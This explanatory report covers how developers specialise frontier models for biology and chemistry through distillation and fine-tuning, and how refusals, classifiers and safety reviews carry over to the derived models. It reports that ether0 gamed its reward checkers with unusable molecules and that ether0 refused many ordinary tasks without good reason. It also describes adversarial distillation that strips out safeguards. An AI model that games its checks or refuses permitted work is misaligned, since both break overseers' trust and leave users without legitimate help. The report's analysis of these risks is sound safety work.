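# Adapting frontier AI models to the life sciences and other fields: distillation, specialisation and safety

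## Specialised models, distillation and safeguards: the basic ideas

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models also make versions for particular fields, sometimes through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that developers may use or authorise distillation to produce smaller versions of their flagship models or adapt them to specialised fields such as the life sciences. It warns that malicious actors can use the same technique to copy a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

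The Forum directs that warning at outsiders who copy a model without permission. A company that adapts its own model faces a milder form of the problem, because it also creates a new model and has to check whether the old protections still work in it.

### Weights, teachers and students

Underneath, a language model is a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine what the model computes from any input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *AI Insights*, a guide to distillation that the British government updated in March 2026.

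A chemist at a drug company might upload test results for forty candidate molecules and ask an AI assistant which variant to make next, given that the most potent ones so far have also been the most toxic. A general frontier model can attempt this. To get better answers, a developer can fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen body of data, perhaps a few thousand worked problems in medicinal chemistry. The result is the same model with somewhat altered weights.

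In distillation, the developer gives the chemistry problems to a large model (the teacher), records its answers and trains a second, usually smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. The prompts and recorded answers are called the transfer set. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's internal values, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words at each point in an answer, which hold more information than the finished text. Distillation overlaps with fine-tuning because the student is often an existing model, which is then fine-tuned on text the teacher wrote.

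Distillation is attractive because the student is cheaper to run than the teacher. The British guide estimates that a student keeps 80% to 95% of the teacher's quality on the chosen task. A student with 8 billion parameters typically answers in under a tenth of a second on a single chip, while a teacher with 70 billion might need several chips and several seconds. These figures are rules of thumb, and the guide does not tie them to a particular test. The student also loses breadth. One trained on biomedical text will probably do badly at software engineering, because its transfer set contained none. The guide adds that such a student may inherit the teacher's safety filters for the field along with its vocabulary. However, a transfer set made up entirely of helpful chemistry answers gives the student very little from which to learn when to decline.

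### Authorised and adversarial distillation

The Forum calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company, or when an open-source model comes with a licence that permits it. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives the typical case of Black Forest Labs, an image-generator company that distilled its premium model into smaller versions and released their weights. OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. These customers are outside the company and aren't working from an open model, but they have the developer's permission, so it makes sense to count their distillation as authorised too.

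Adversarial distillation is done without that permission. The people doing it usually see only the teacher's outputs, often through covert or indirect access, and often break the developer's terms of use. The quality of their copy depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited a report in which Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to distillation attempts by the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That count depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which traffic was distillation. This is hard to judge because, as the Forum acknowledges, every method on its list of adversarial techniques also has benign uses.

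Authorised and unauthorised distillation can use identical training. Permission matters for safety mostly because it affects who controls the student model. A developer that distils its own model can test the student, train it to refuse harmful requests and apply the usual controls, whereas someone who has copied a model covertly has little reason to do so. But permission alone does not change what a student will refuse, so an untested authorised student could be no safer than a pirated one.

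### The layers of protection

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI warns that a copied model may give help that the original model would have refused or that the original safeguards would have blocked. A refusal is the model's own answer, while a block comes from other software that stops an answer the model would otherwise have delivered.

Developers layer several of these kinds of protection around a frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, calls this defence in depth.

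| Protection | How it works | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training gives the model a tendency to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones | In the weights |
| Blocking classifiers | Separate models read requests or answers and stop dangerous ones in real time | In software around the model |
| Monitoring | Software and human reviewers look for misuse, and the developer can suspend the account | In the developer's systems and staff |
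| Access checks | The developer verifies who a customer is and what the customer wants the model for | In the developer's procedures and contracts |
| Security of the weights | Encryption, isolated computers and restricted access make theft harder | In the developer's infrastructure |

The mix of safeguards varies between releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets out the claims the company might make about a release: that malicious users cannot get past the refusals, that monitoring would stop them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI relies chiefly on access checks for that biology model and runs no real-time blocking. One consideration is computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI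 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for new monitoring at the company.

Refusal training is the only protection in the table that is built into the model's weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights also gets the refusals, though further training can alter them, but doesn't get the classifiers, monitoring or access checks. Those stay with the developer, who must add them again to each new model. A student model in distillation has its own weights, so it learns to refuse only if its training teaches it to.

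Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of the model weights among the measures that OpenAI introduced while developing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Encryption guards against theft of the weights, but it does not prevent distillation from outputs, which requires only the model's answers.

### Dual-use knowledge

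The refusal boundary is the line between the requests a model answers and those it declines. It is hard to draw in biology because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Suppose a graduate student runs a reaction to copy a stretch of DNA and it produces nothing. She describes what she did and asks what went wrong. To answer well, the model has to work back from the failure to its probable cause, such as an ingredient left too long at room temperature or a wrong machine setting. This takes the same skill whatever the experiment is for, and it is often hard to infer the purpose from the request.

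OpenAI's own tests reflect the overlap. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card includes, among its tests of beneficial capabilities, one of whether the model can connect changes in a laboratory procedure with their results, for purposes that include troubleshooting. Its risk evaluations include TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory, introduced realistic errors, described the failed outcomes and asked for the fix. The set has 52 procedures with three questions each. OpenAI describes the two groups of evaluations as related but distinct, and some of the risk evaluations are closer to weapons work. But a model that gets better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures will tend to score higher on both troubleshooting tests, so OpenAI will report the same improvement as both a benefit and a sign of increased risk.

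### High and Critical capability

Because it is hard to tell a user's purpose from a request, OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model would enable someone to do. In OpenAI's summary, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

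The April 2025 framework has more exact wording for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have had anyway, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as other AI tools improve. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the High level.

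A model meets the Critical definition if it can do either of two things. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the top category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, once someone has connected the model to tools and equipment.

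A High model needs strong safeguards against misuse and matching security controls before OpenAI releases it outside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI committed in 2025 to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. These definitions may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. They were still in use that November, when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, in an assessment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

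The ratings describe what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Two models with the same High rating can therefore respond very differently to questions from an unknown user.

### Why biologists want specialised models

Some of the demand for specialised models comes from the needs of research rather than from safeguards. Biologists have more data than they can work through, especially in genomics and protein analysis, and drug development is slow. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 10 to 15 years from discovering a drug target to US approval, with only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials getting through. A model with better knowledge of the field could shorten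 parts of that process.

The other reason to build specialised models is to reduce refusals. The developer of a general model has limited means of telling a virologist from someone who claims to be one. A cautious developer therefore trains the model to refuse a wide range of requests, including some from legitimate scientists, a problem known as over-refusal. OpenAI came close to acknowledging this problem when it trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, unlike the general model GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries.

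It is harder to establish how often working biologists meet such refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 29.2% of the questions in a test of biorisk knowledge that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5 declined 1.8%. Because the questions cover knowledge relevant to biological threats, a general model may be right to refuse some of them. The figures do not measure how often either model wrongly refuses to help with ordinary laboratory work.

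The balance between the two motives may be shifting towards access. Biologists already use another kind of specialised software, narrow design tools that generate protein structures or sequences. In *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, OpenAI claims that its latest general models match or outperform these tools on most of the protein tasks it tried, using only reasoning and code. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures, and specialised tools helped supply sequences and select candidates for the laboratory tests. If the result holds up, a biologist may gain less from a model with extra training in biology than from permission to use what the general model can already do.

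### Three ways to specialise

A developer can train a new student model by distillation, as in the drug-discovery example. The student has its own weights and is usually cheaper to run, but its developer must build or rebuild all its safeguards, including refusals.

Another option is to train the same model further. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving GPT-5.5 additional training in the life sciences. Such training changes weights that affect both the model's skills and its refusals, so it can change what the model refuses even when the developer does not intend it to. OpenAI deliberately made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuse less in advanced biology, but trained it to keep refusing requests that would meaningfully enable weaponisation.

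A developer can also change the refusal boundary without changing the weights. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October 2026 to approved organisations only, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data and no new fine-tuning. It declined 9.4% of the biorisk questions, about a third of Astra's rate. One set of weights can evidently support more than one boundary. The boundary can also be made more cautious. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that it trained the model to be able to apply a more conservative boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. The decision about which users to flag is made outside the weights.

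## How a general model is turned into a specialist

If a general model doesn't know a field well enough, the developer has to turn to training, because changing what the model refuses won't help. The main methods are continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and a single project often combines several.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Training methods all adjust the model's weights so that some tokens become more probable and others less. They differ in whether the developer uses raw text, worked answers, an automatic checker or another model to decide which tokens to favour.

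### Field data, worked answers and checkable problems

Continued pretraining trains a model the way it was first trained, by predicting the next token, but on plain text from one field, such as journal articles or protein sequences. The model learns more about the field but may lose some of its earlier training. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. The company trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, on internal company documents, and the model became worse at following instructions. To limit the damage, the company mixed in general chat prompts with answers from the original Qwen3-8B. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well, presumably because they were less like what the smaller model would have written.

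Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions with worked answers. The loss for each token in an answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Training reduces the average loss, so the model learns to answer like the examples. Experts can write the examples, but their time is expensive in a field like medicinal chemistry, which is one reason to have a teacher model write them instead.

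Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check the answers. A developer might ask for a molecule with a given chemical formula and have a program count the atoms. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem and the checker rewards each one, usually with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then works out how each answer compares with the rest of its group:

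advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Since nobody has to supply worked answers, the model can learn to give better answers than any the developer has. However, the reward applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which step went wrong.

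### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a model learns from another model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small networks to reproduce the probabilities that a large network gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. They called these probabilities soft targets.

Suppose a teacher has to complete the sentence "The solubility of this compound is ..." and is choosing between "high", "moderate" and "low", with logits of 4, 2 and 0. It converts them into probabilities with this formula, where z is a logit and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1:

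p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

| Next word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| moderate | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| low | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

The correct label, "high", gives the student no information about "moderate" or "low". The teacher's probabilities also show that this compound is much closer to moderate than to low solubility. At a temperature of T = 1, the two smaller probabilities have little effect on training. Raising the temperature gives them more weight without changing the order of the three.

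The student's loss combines the correct label with the teacher's probabilities:

loss = a × cross-entropy + (1 − a) × T² × KL(teacher, student)

Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer at T = 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all possible answers of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, with both models at temperature T. It is zero when the two distributions match. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) also defines the loss as a linear combination of a label term and a distillation term. Hinton and his co-authors wrote the distillation term as a cross-entropy with the soft targets, which differs from KL only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

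A student with logits of 4, 0 and 2 ranks the right word first but puts the other two in the wrong order. Its cross-entropy is 0.143, the same as the teacher's, so the mistake can't be detected from the label alone. The mistake raises the KL term to 0.203 at T = 1, and to 0.619 at T = 2 after multiplying by T². With a = 0.1, the total loss at T = 2 is 0.571, nearly all of it from the wrong order.

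The soft-target term is multiplied by T² because a higher temperature weakens its training signal in two ways. The signal for each logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities, divided by T, and at high temperatures that difference also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. Multiplying by T² keeps the balance between the soft targets and the correct labels about the same when a developer tries different temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels than on the soft targets. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

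"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gave to each possible digit. In speech recognition, a single model distilled from ten kept more than 80% of the gain that the ten together had achieved over one model in classifying individual frames of sound.

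A developer that has the teacher's weights can train the student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate calculations, not only its probabilities. *AI Insights* calls this feature-based distillation.

### Training on the teacher's written answers

When only the teacher's text is available, distillation becomes supervised fine-tuning on that text. The British guide recommends 2,000 to 5,000 starting prompts that cover the main tasks in the field and include unusual cases. The developer asks the teacher for its reasoning as well as its answers, reviews about a tenth of the responses, and sets aside 10% to 20% to check the student's progress. The developer then collects more teacher answers on questions the student gets wrong and trains again, for two or three rounds.

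A student learns the teacher's probabilities slowly from text. In the solubility example, the teacher at T = 1 would write "low" about once in 63 attempts, so the student would need hundreds of answers about that one compound to learn the probabilities in the table. Thinking Machines Lab points out that training on sampled text still has the same objective, on average, as training on the full probabilities.

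A bigger problem is that the student trains only on answers the teacher wrote from start to finish. When the student works alone and makes a mistake the teacher never makes, its training hasn't covered how to continue, and more mistakes tend to follow. This problem is worst in long answers. The lab also cites research from 2023 showing that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

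### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answers and the teacher model scores them. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with off-policy distillation, in which the student learns from fixed text written by the teacher.

The student first writes an answer, or part of one. The teacher then reads it and computes the probability it would itself have given to each token, and the training program calculates a penalty:

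penalty = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

In the solubility example, suppose a poor student gives "low" a probability of 0.5, where the teacher gives it 0.016. If the student writes "low", its penalty is about 3.4. If it gives "high" a probability of 0.4 and writes that instead, the penalty is about −0.8, in effect a reward. The average penalty over everything the student might write is called the reverse KL divergence. It is large mainly when the student writes things the teacher would not, whereas ordinary KL is large mainly when the student gives too little probability to things the teacher would write.

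The marks therefore show where an answer went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning get the heaviest penalties. The final answer is wrong but gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens.

On-policy distillation can also take much less computation than reinforcement learning or training on a teacher's written answers. The lab reproduces figures from the developers of Qwen3, who reached 67.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems with 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% with about 1,800 chip-hours of on-policy distillation. In its own replication, the lab raised a student from 60% to 70% on the same test using roughly 77,000 prompts. It estimated that training on the teacher's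 written answers would have required about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether those answers already existed. That estimate extrapolates a trend, and both results come from mathematics, so the savings in biology could be quite different. The method has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 that describe it or something close to it.

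A student model that has never seen a field's vocabulary will almost never write the right tokens, so the teacher has nothing to reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore adds the knowledge through continued pretraining before distilling. Another drawback is that reverse KL favours one good way of answering over several. Jin, Min and colleagues show in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that when the teacher is uncertain, reverse KL makes the student's output less varied and training less stable. The loss of variety could be a problem in molecular design, where a chemist usually wants a range of candidates.

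### ether0, from base model to release

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, has published enough about its chemistry model ether0 for readers to follow its development from start to finish. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) started from an open 24-billion-parameter chat model from the French company Mistral. They assembled 640,730 problems (a conference abstract of the paper gives 577,790) of 18 kinds, such as predicting the product of a reaction or making a molecule more soluble. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction, so software can check it. The paper covers the first four stages below, and FutureHouse's model card for ether0 covers the last.

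| Stage | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral's model and 14,021 examples of reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1, shortened | A model that reasons before it answers with a molecule |
| Specialist reinforcement learning | That model and groups of related problems | Seven specialist models |
| Distillation | Mistral's original model, 186,010 answers from the specialists and the 14,021 earlier examples | One model with most of the specialists' skills |
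| General reinforcement learning | The combined model and all kinds of problem | The model whose scores the paper reports |
| Safety training | That model and training to refuse certain requests | The released model |

In the third stage, which FutureHouse calls distillation, the student model trains on written answers from seven specialist teachers. The teachers were the same size as the student, so the aim was to merge their skills rather than to make a smaller model. The team kept only correct answers and used another model to filter out garbled reasoning, which raised the final test score by a few percentage points. The combined model did worse than the specialists on some tasks, including solubility, but made up the difference in the next stage.

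The first stage can also count as distillation by the paper's definition, since the examples came from another model. That model, DeepSeek-R1, got under 1% of its answers right on many of the chemistry tasks. The team kept the wrong answers because it wanted to show the student model what long reasoning looks like. Most of the improvement in chemistry came later, from reinforcement learning. The *ether0* release post (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which the model had no worked examples and scored zero for the first 100 training steps. It then got a few answers right by chance and improved from there.

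During reinforcement learning, up to 90% of the problems in a batch could give no training signal because the model got all of its attempts right or all wrong, so the team kept a store of problems that the model solved only sometimes. The model also learned to satisfy the checkers with molecules that no chemist would want. To prevent this, the team required every ring and small fragment in an answer to have appeared in a molecule from the source data.

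On open-ended questions, the finished model scored higher than every general model in the comparison, all from 2025 or earlier, and higher than four chemistry experts working without reference tools. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%. It predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples, while a purpose-built program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions reached 64.1% on the same test. But the model lost its ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions, and it does poorly on standard chemistry exams.

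FutureHouse did the safety training last, teaching ether0 to refuse requests involving compounds on two control lists of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and requests about topics such as making explosives or poisons. FutureHouse monitors use of the model on its own platform, but it also released the weights, and downloaded copies have the refusal training without the monitoring. The scores in the paper predate the safety training, though the model card includes a chart for the released version.

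The refusals were too broad. *MolRGen* (2026), an independent benchmark for molecule generation, gave ether0 1,000 prompts, and the model declined at least once on 983 of them. It refused about 11% of all attempts to generate a molecule, often on ordinary optimisation tasks, and the researchers judged most of the refusals they inspected to be unwarranted. It also refused about 40% of requests to predict a property. The second figure is weaker evidence against the safety training, because FutureHouse built ether0 to answer with molecules and warns users not to ask it for a property's value.

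### GPT-4b micro and TxGemma

OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, an experimental model for designing proteins, by a method closer to continued pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), the company began with a "scaled-down version of GPT‑4o", its general model at the time, and trained it further on protein sequences, along with biological text and data on protein structure. Many of the sequences came with a written description, evolutionarily related sequences or a list of interacting proteins, so that scientists could prompt the model for proteins with particular properties.

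Distillation is one way to make a scaled-down model such as GPT-4b micro, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the model or call the process distillation. It would therefore be wrong to cite GPT-4b micro as an example of distillation.

Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up, used the model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests, more than 30% of the model's suggestions for one protein beat the natural version on key markers, while conventional screens typically have a hit rate below 10%. OpenAI and Retro reported these results themselves, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

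Google made TxGemma, a family of models for drug development, mainly by supervised fine-tuning. *TxGemma* (2025) attributes the models' performance to large sets of therapeutic instructions and to Gemma-2, the general model they are built on. Its conclusion does not mention distillation. TxGemma includes conversational versions that can explain their predictions, whereas ether0 lost the ability to chat, so specialisation does not always remove that ability. Google released the models openly so that researchers can specialise them further with their own private data.

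### What limits a student

A student can be too small to learn everything its teacher knows. When Hinton's group shrank the student in the digit experiment to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures worked better than high ones, which suggests that a very small network learns best when it ignores some of the teacher's finer distinctions. According to *AI Insights*, language-model students with 1 to 7 billion parameters offer the best balance of quality and cost, and those above 13 billion are too expensive to run to be worth distilling. FutureHouse's ether0 has 24 billion parameters, but its distillation wasn't meant to save money.

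A larger teacher doesn't necessarily help. According to the conference abstract of *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered. In one of the paper's experiments, teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family were indistinguishable to the student.

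The coverage of the transfer set also matters, although a student can sometimes learn what the set leaves out. In another version of the digit experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because a single internal value made it answer "3" too rarely. After they corrected that value, it recognised 98.6% of the threes, despite never having seen one in training. It had evidently learned a good deal about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. With only 7s and 8s in the transfer set, however, the student still got 13.2% of the test wrong after a similar correction. A language model that learns only from written answers gets less information, since the text omits the probabilities of everything the teacher didn't write.

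Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers also helps, but not on every task. FutureHouse tested this by distilling a version of its model from the same answers with the reasoning removed. The version trained with reasoning did better on most tasks, and much better at proposing a molecule with a given formula. It had no clear advantage at changing a molecule's solubility or completing a partial molecule.

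## How developers permit and review adaptation

Specialising a model requires access to its answers, internal values or weights, depending on the method. The developer decides who gets each kind of access, and that decision largely determines who can test the specialised model and who can switch it off.

| Who does the training | What the original developer provides | Who controls the finished model |
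|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, within the company | The developer |
| A partner with a negotiated licence | Whatever the contract allows | The partner, within the terms of the contract |
| A customer of a hosted service | A training service on the developer's computers | The developer runs the model, and the customer chooses the training data |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | The weights | Whoever did the training |

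OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 itself, so it could decide how to train and test the model and which customers to serve. In all the other arrangements, the developer gives up some of that control.

### Apple's licence to distil Gemini

A negotiated licence reportedly gives Apple more access to Google's Gemini than ordinary customers have. In January 2026 Apple agreed a multi-year deal with Google to base its AI models on Gemini, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Two months later the technology news outlet The Information reported that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models. Gruber (2026) quotes the passage, which cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) also quotes a claim that Apple's student models can learn to imitate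 Gemini's internal calculations as well as its answers. Ordinary customers couldn't train a model this way because they see only the answers.

Apple can also train on Gemini's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, according to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes this reasoning as a prime target for people who copy models covertly.

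9to5Mac carried the same story, but all these outlets relied on The Information, so they don't independently confirm it. Apple later confirmed the central point when Amar Subramanya, its vice president of AI, described the company's 2026 models as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". It is still unclear from his statement how much access Apple has.

Some of the new Apple models run on servers and others on the company's devices. One on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. When Apple announced the models, it had not published benchmark results or details of the training data and methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of Gemini's ability and refusal behaviour had passed to the student models.

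A model that runs on a phone doesn't have to send its answers to Google, so Google can't check them with classifiers or monitoring on its own servers. Apple has to provide any such protection. This probably matters little for a phone assistant, but it would matter much more if a pharmaceutical company negotiated the same rights over a model with High capability in biology. The original developer's only protections against misuse would then be the contract and whatever refusals the student had learned.

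### Hosted fine-tuning

With a hosted service, the customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains the model and runs it on its own computers. The customer never receives the weights. The developer can therefore monitor how people use the model and withdraw it, even though the customer chose the training data. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists access to fine-tuning among the things it could vary according to how much it trusts each customer.

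OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's notice to developers sets out the stages:

- On 7 May 2026 the company stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform.
- On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs.

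Customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying general models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI gave companies with specialised versions of GPT-4.1 three months' notice that those versions would stop working. These companies will lose the ability to train new ones on the platform eight days before the shutdown. OpenAI recommends moving to GPT-6 Luna, one of its general models, and says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

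The closure probably also ends self-serve distillation at OpenAI, since the last step in distilling from written answers is a fine-tuning job. OpenAI could still make private arrangements with selected customers, because the notice covers only the self-serve platform.

In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to having a suit tailored. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to frontier models needing less fine-tuning. That explanation would fit GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI made without fine-tuning.

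The closure removes one way a customer could weaken an OpenAI model's refusals, deliberately or by accident. But a laboratory that needs a model trained on its own data may turn to open weights instead, and then no developer monitors how it uses the model.

### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can set conditions in the licence but has few practical ways to enforce them. It also does not decide what versions adapted by others will refuse. For example, FutureHouse built ether0 from a Mistral model and chose its refusals itself.

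The original developer's best opportunity to review the risk is before it releases the weights. In its framework, OpenAI lists releasing the weights, or letting customers fine-tune, as changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date even though the model itself is the same. It also says that testers should match their methods to the access users will have, which may mean fine-tuning the model themselves if the company plans to release the weights. Testers need to do this before release because a model that refuses every dangerous question might answer many of them after a little further training.

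OpenAI describes any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. If someone finds a new method, the developer can add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw access to it, but can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded.

### When a derived model needs new tests

Under OpenAI's framework, a new or updated release needs review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address the risk. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out how a release could lead to severe harm, what protections the company plans, and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples of releases that need review:

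- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially extends what AI can do
- an existing model that it will release under significantly different conditions, such as with fine-tuning enabled
- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

Under a footnote to the last example, versions that OpenAI makes of a model by distillation, fine-tuning or quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) ordinarily need no extra safety measures if it has already judged the original model to be below the High threshold. The exception is when there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

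This is reasonable for most small students. A student is usually somewhat less capable than its teacher, so if the teacher can't give a novice dangerous help, the student probably can't either. Fully testing every compressed version would also take specialists away from examining riskier models.

The assumption is weaker when a developer trains a model further in one field. Test scores for the chat model that FutureHouse started from, for example, would have been little help in predicting how good ether0 became at chemistry. Training on a large set of specialist data ought to count as a reason to expect a significant increase in capability, but the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. OpenAI also has to run at least some tests, because it can't detect an "unexpected" increase without them.

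Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company updates a biology model every month, and each version scores two points higher than the last on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. No single update looks significant, but after a year the model scores 24 points higher. The company could easily miss this change if it compares each version only with its immediate predecessor, but it will notice if it compares each version with the last one it formally assessed. OpenAI's footnote seems to imply this safer comparison, because it refers to a parent model that OpenAI has already judged against the threshold, but it doesn't explicitly address repeated updates.

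### Relying on the parent model's assessment

The exemption in the footnote doesn't apply when the parent model has already reached High, as GPT-6.2 Astra has in biology and chemistry. But a developer could still skip a new review of a derived model by deciding that the parent's Safeguards Report covers it too.

If OpenAI distilled a High model into a smaller one for laboratories, the student might score slightly lower than its teacher on biology, remain above the threshold, and refuse dangerous questions half as often. Because its capability had fallen, it wouldn't match the framework's example of a distilled model that needs review. It might still need review as a frontier model in its own right, or because the old Safeguards Report no longer fit, but in either case someone would have to decide that it did.

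How much of the original report a company can reuse depends on which safeguards the report relied on. If the main protections were blocking classifiers, monitoring and customer checks, and the company applies all of them to the student, it can reasonably reuse much of the earlier assessment. OpenAI expects to do this often, and says in the framework that most releases may need few new safeguards. But if the report relied on the parent's tendency to refuse, it is poor evidence about a student with different weights. The company would have to repeat the refusal tests on the student, which the clause on derived models doesn't require.

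OpenAI doesn't always interpret its own rules as narrowly as it could. It published a system card with risk evaluations for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is a derived model. But that release was prominent, and the model was designed to refuse less. A company is more likely to rely on the parent model's assessment when it releases a cheaper version that it doesn't consider new in any important way.

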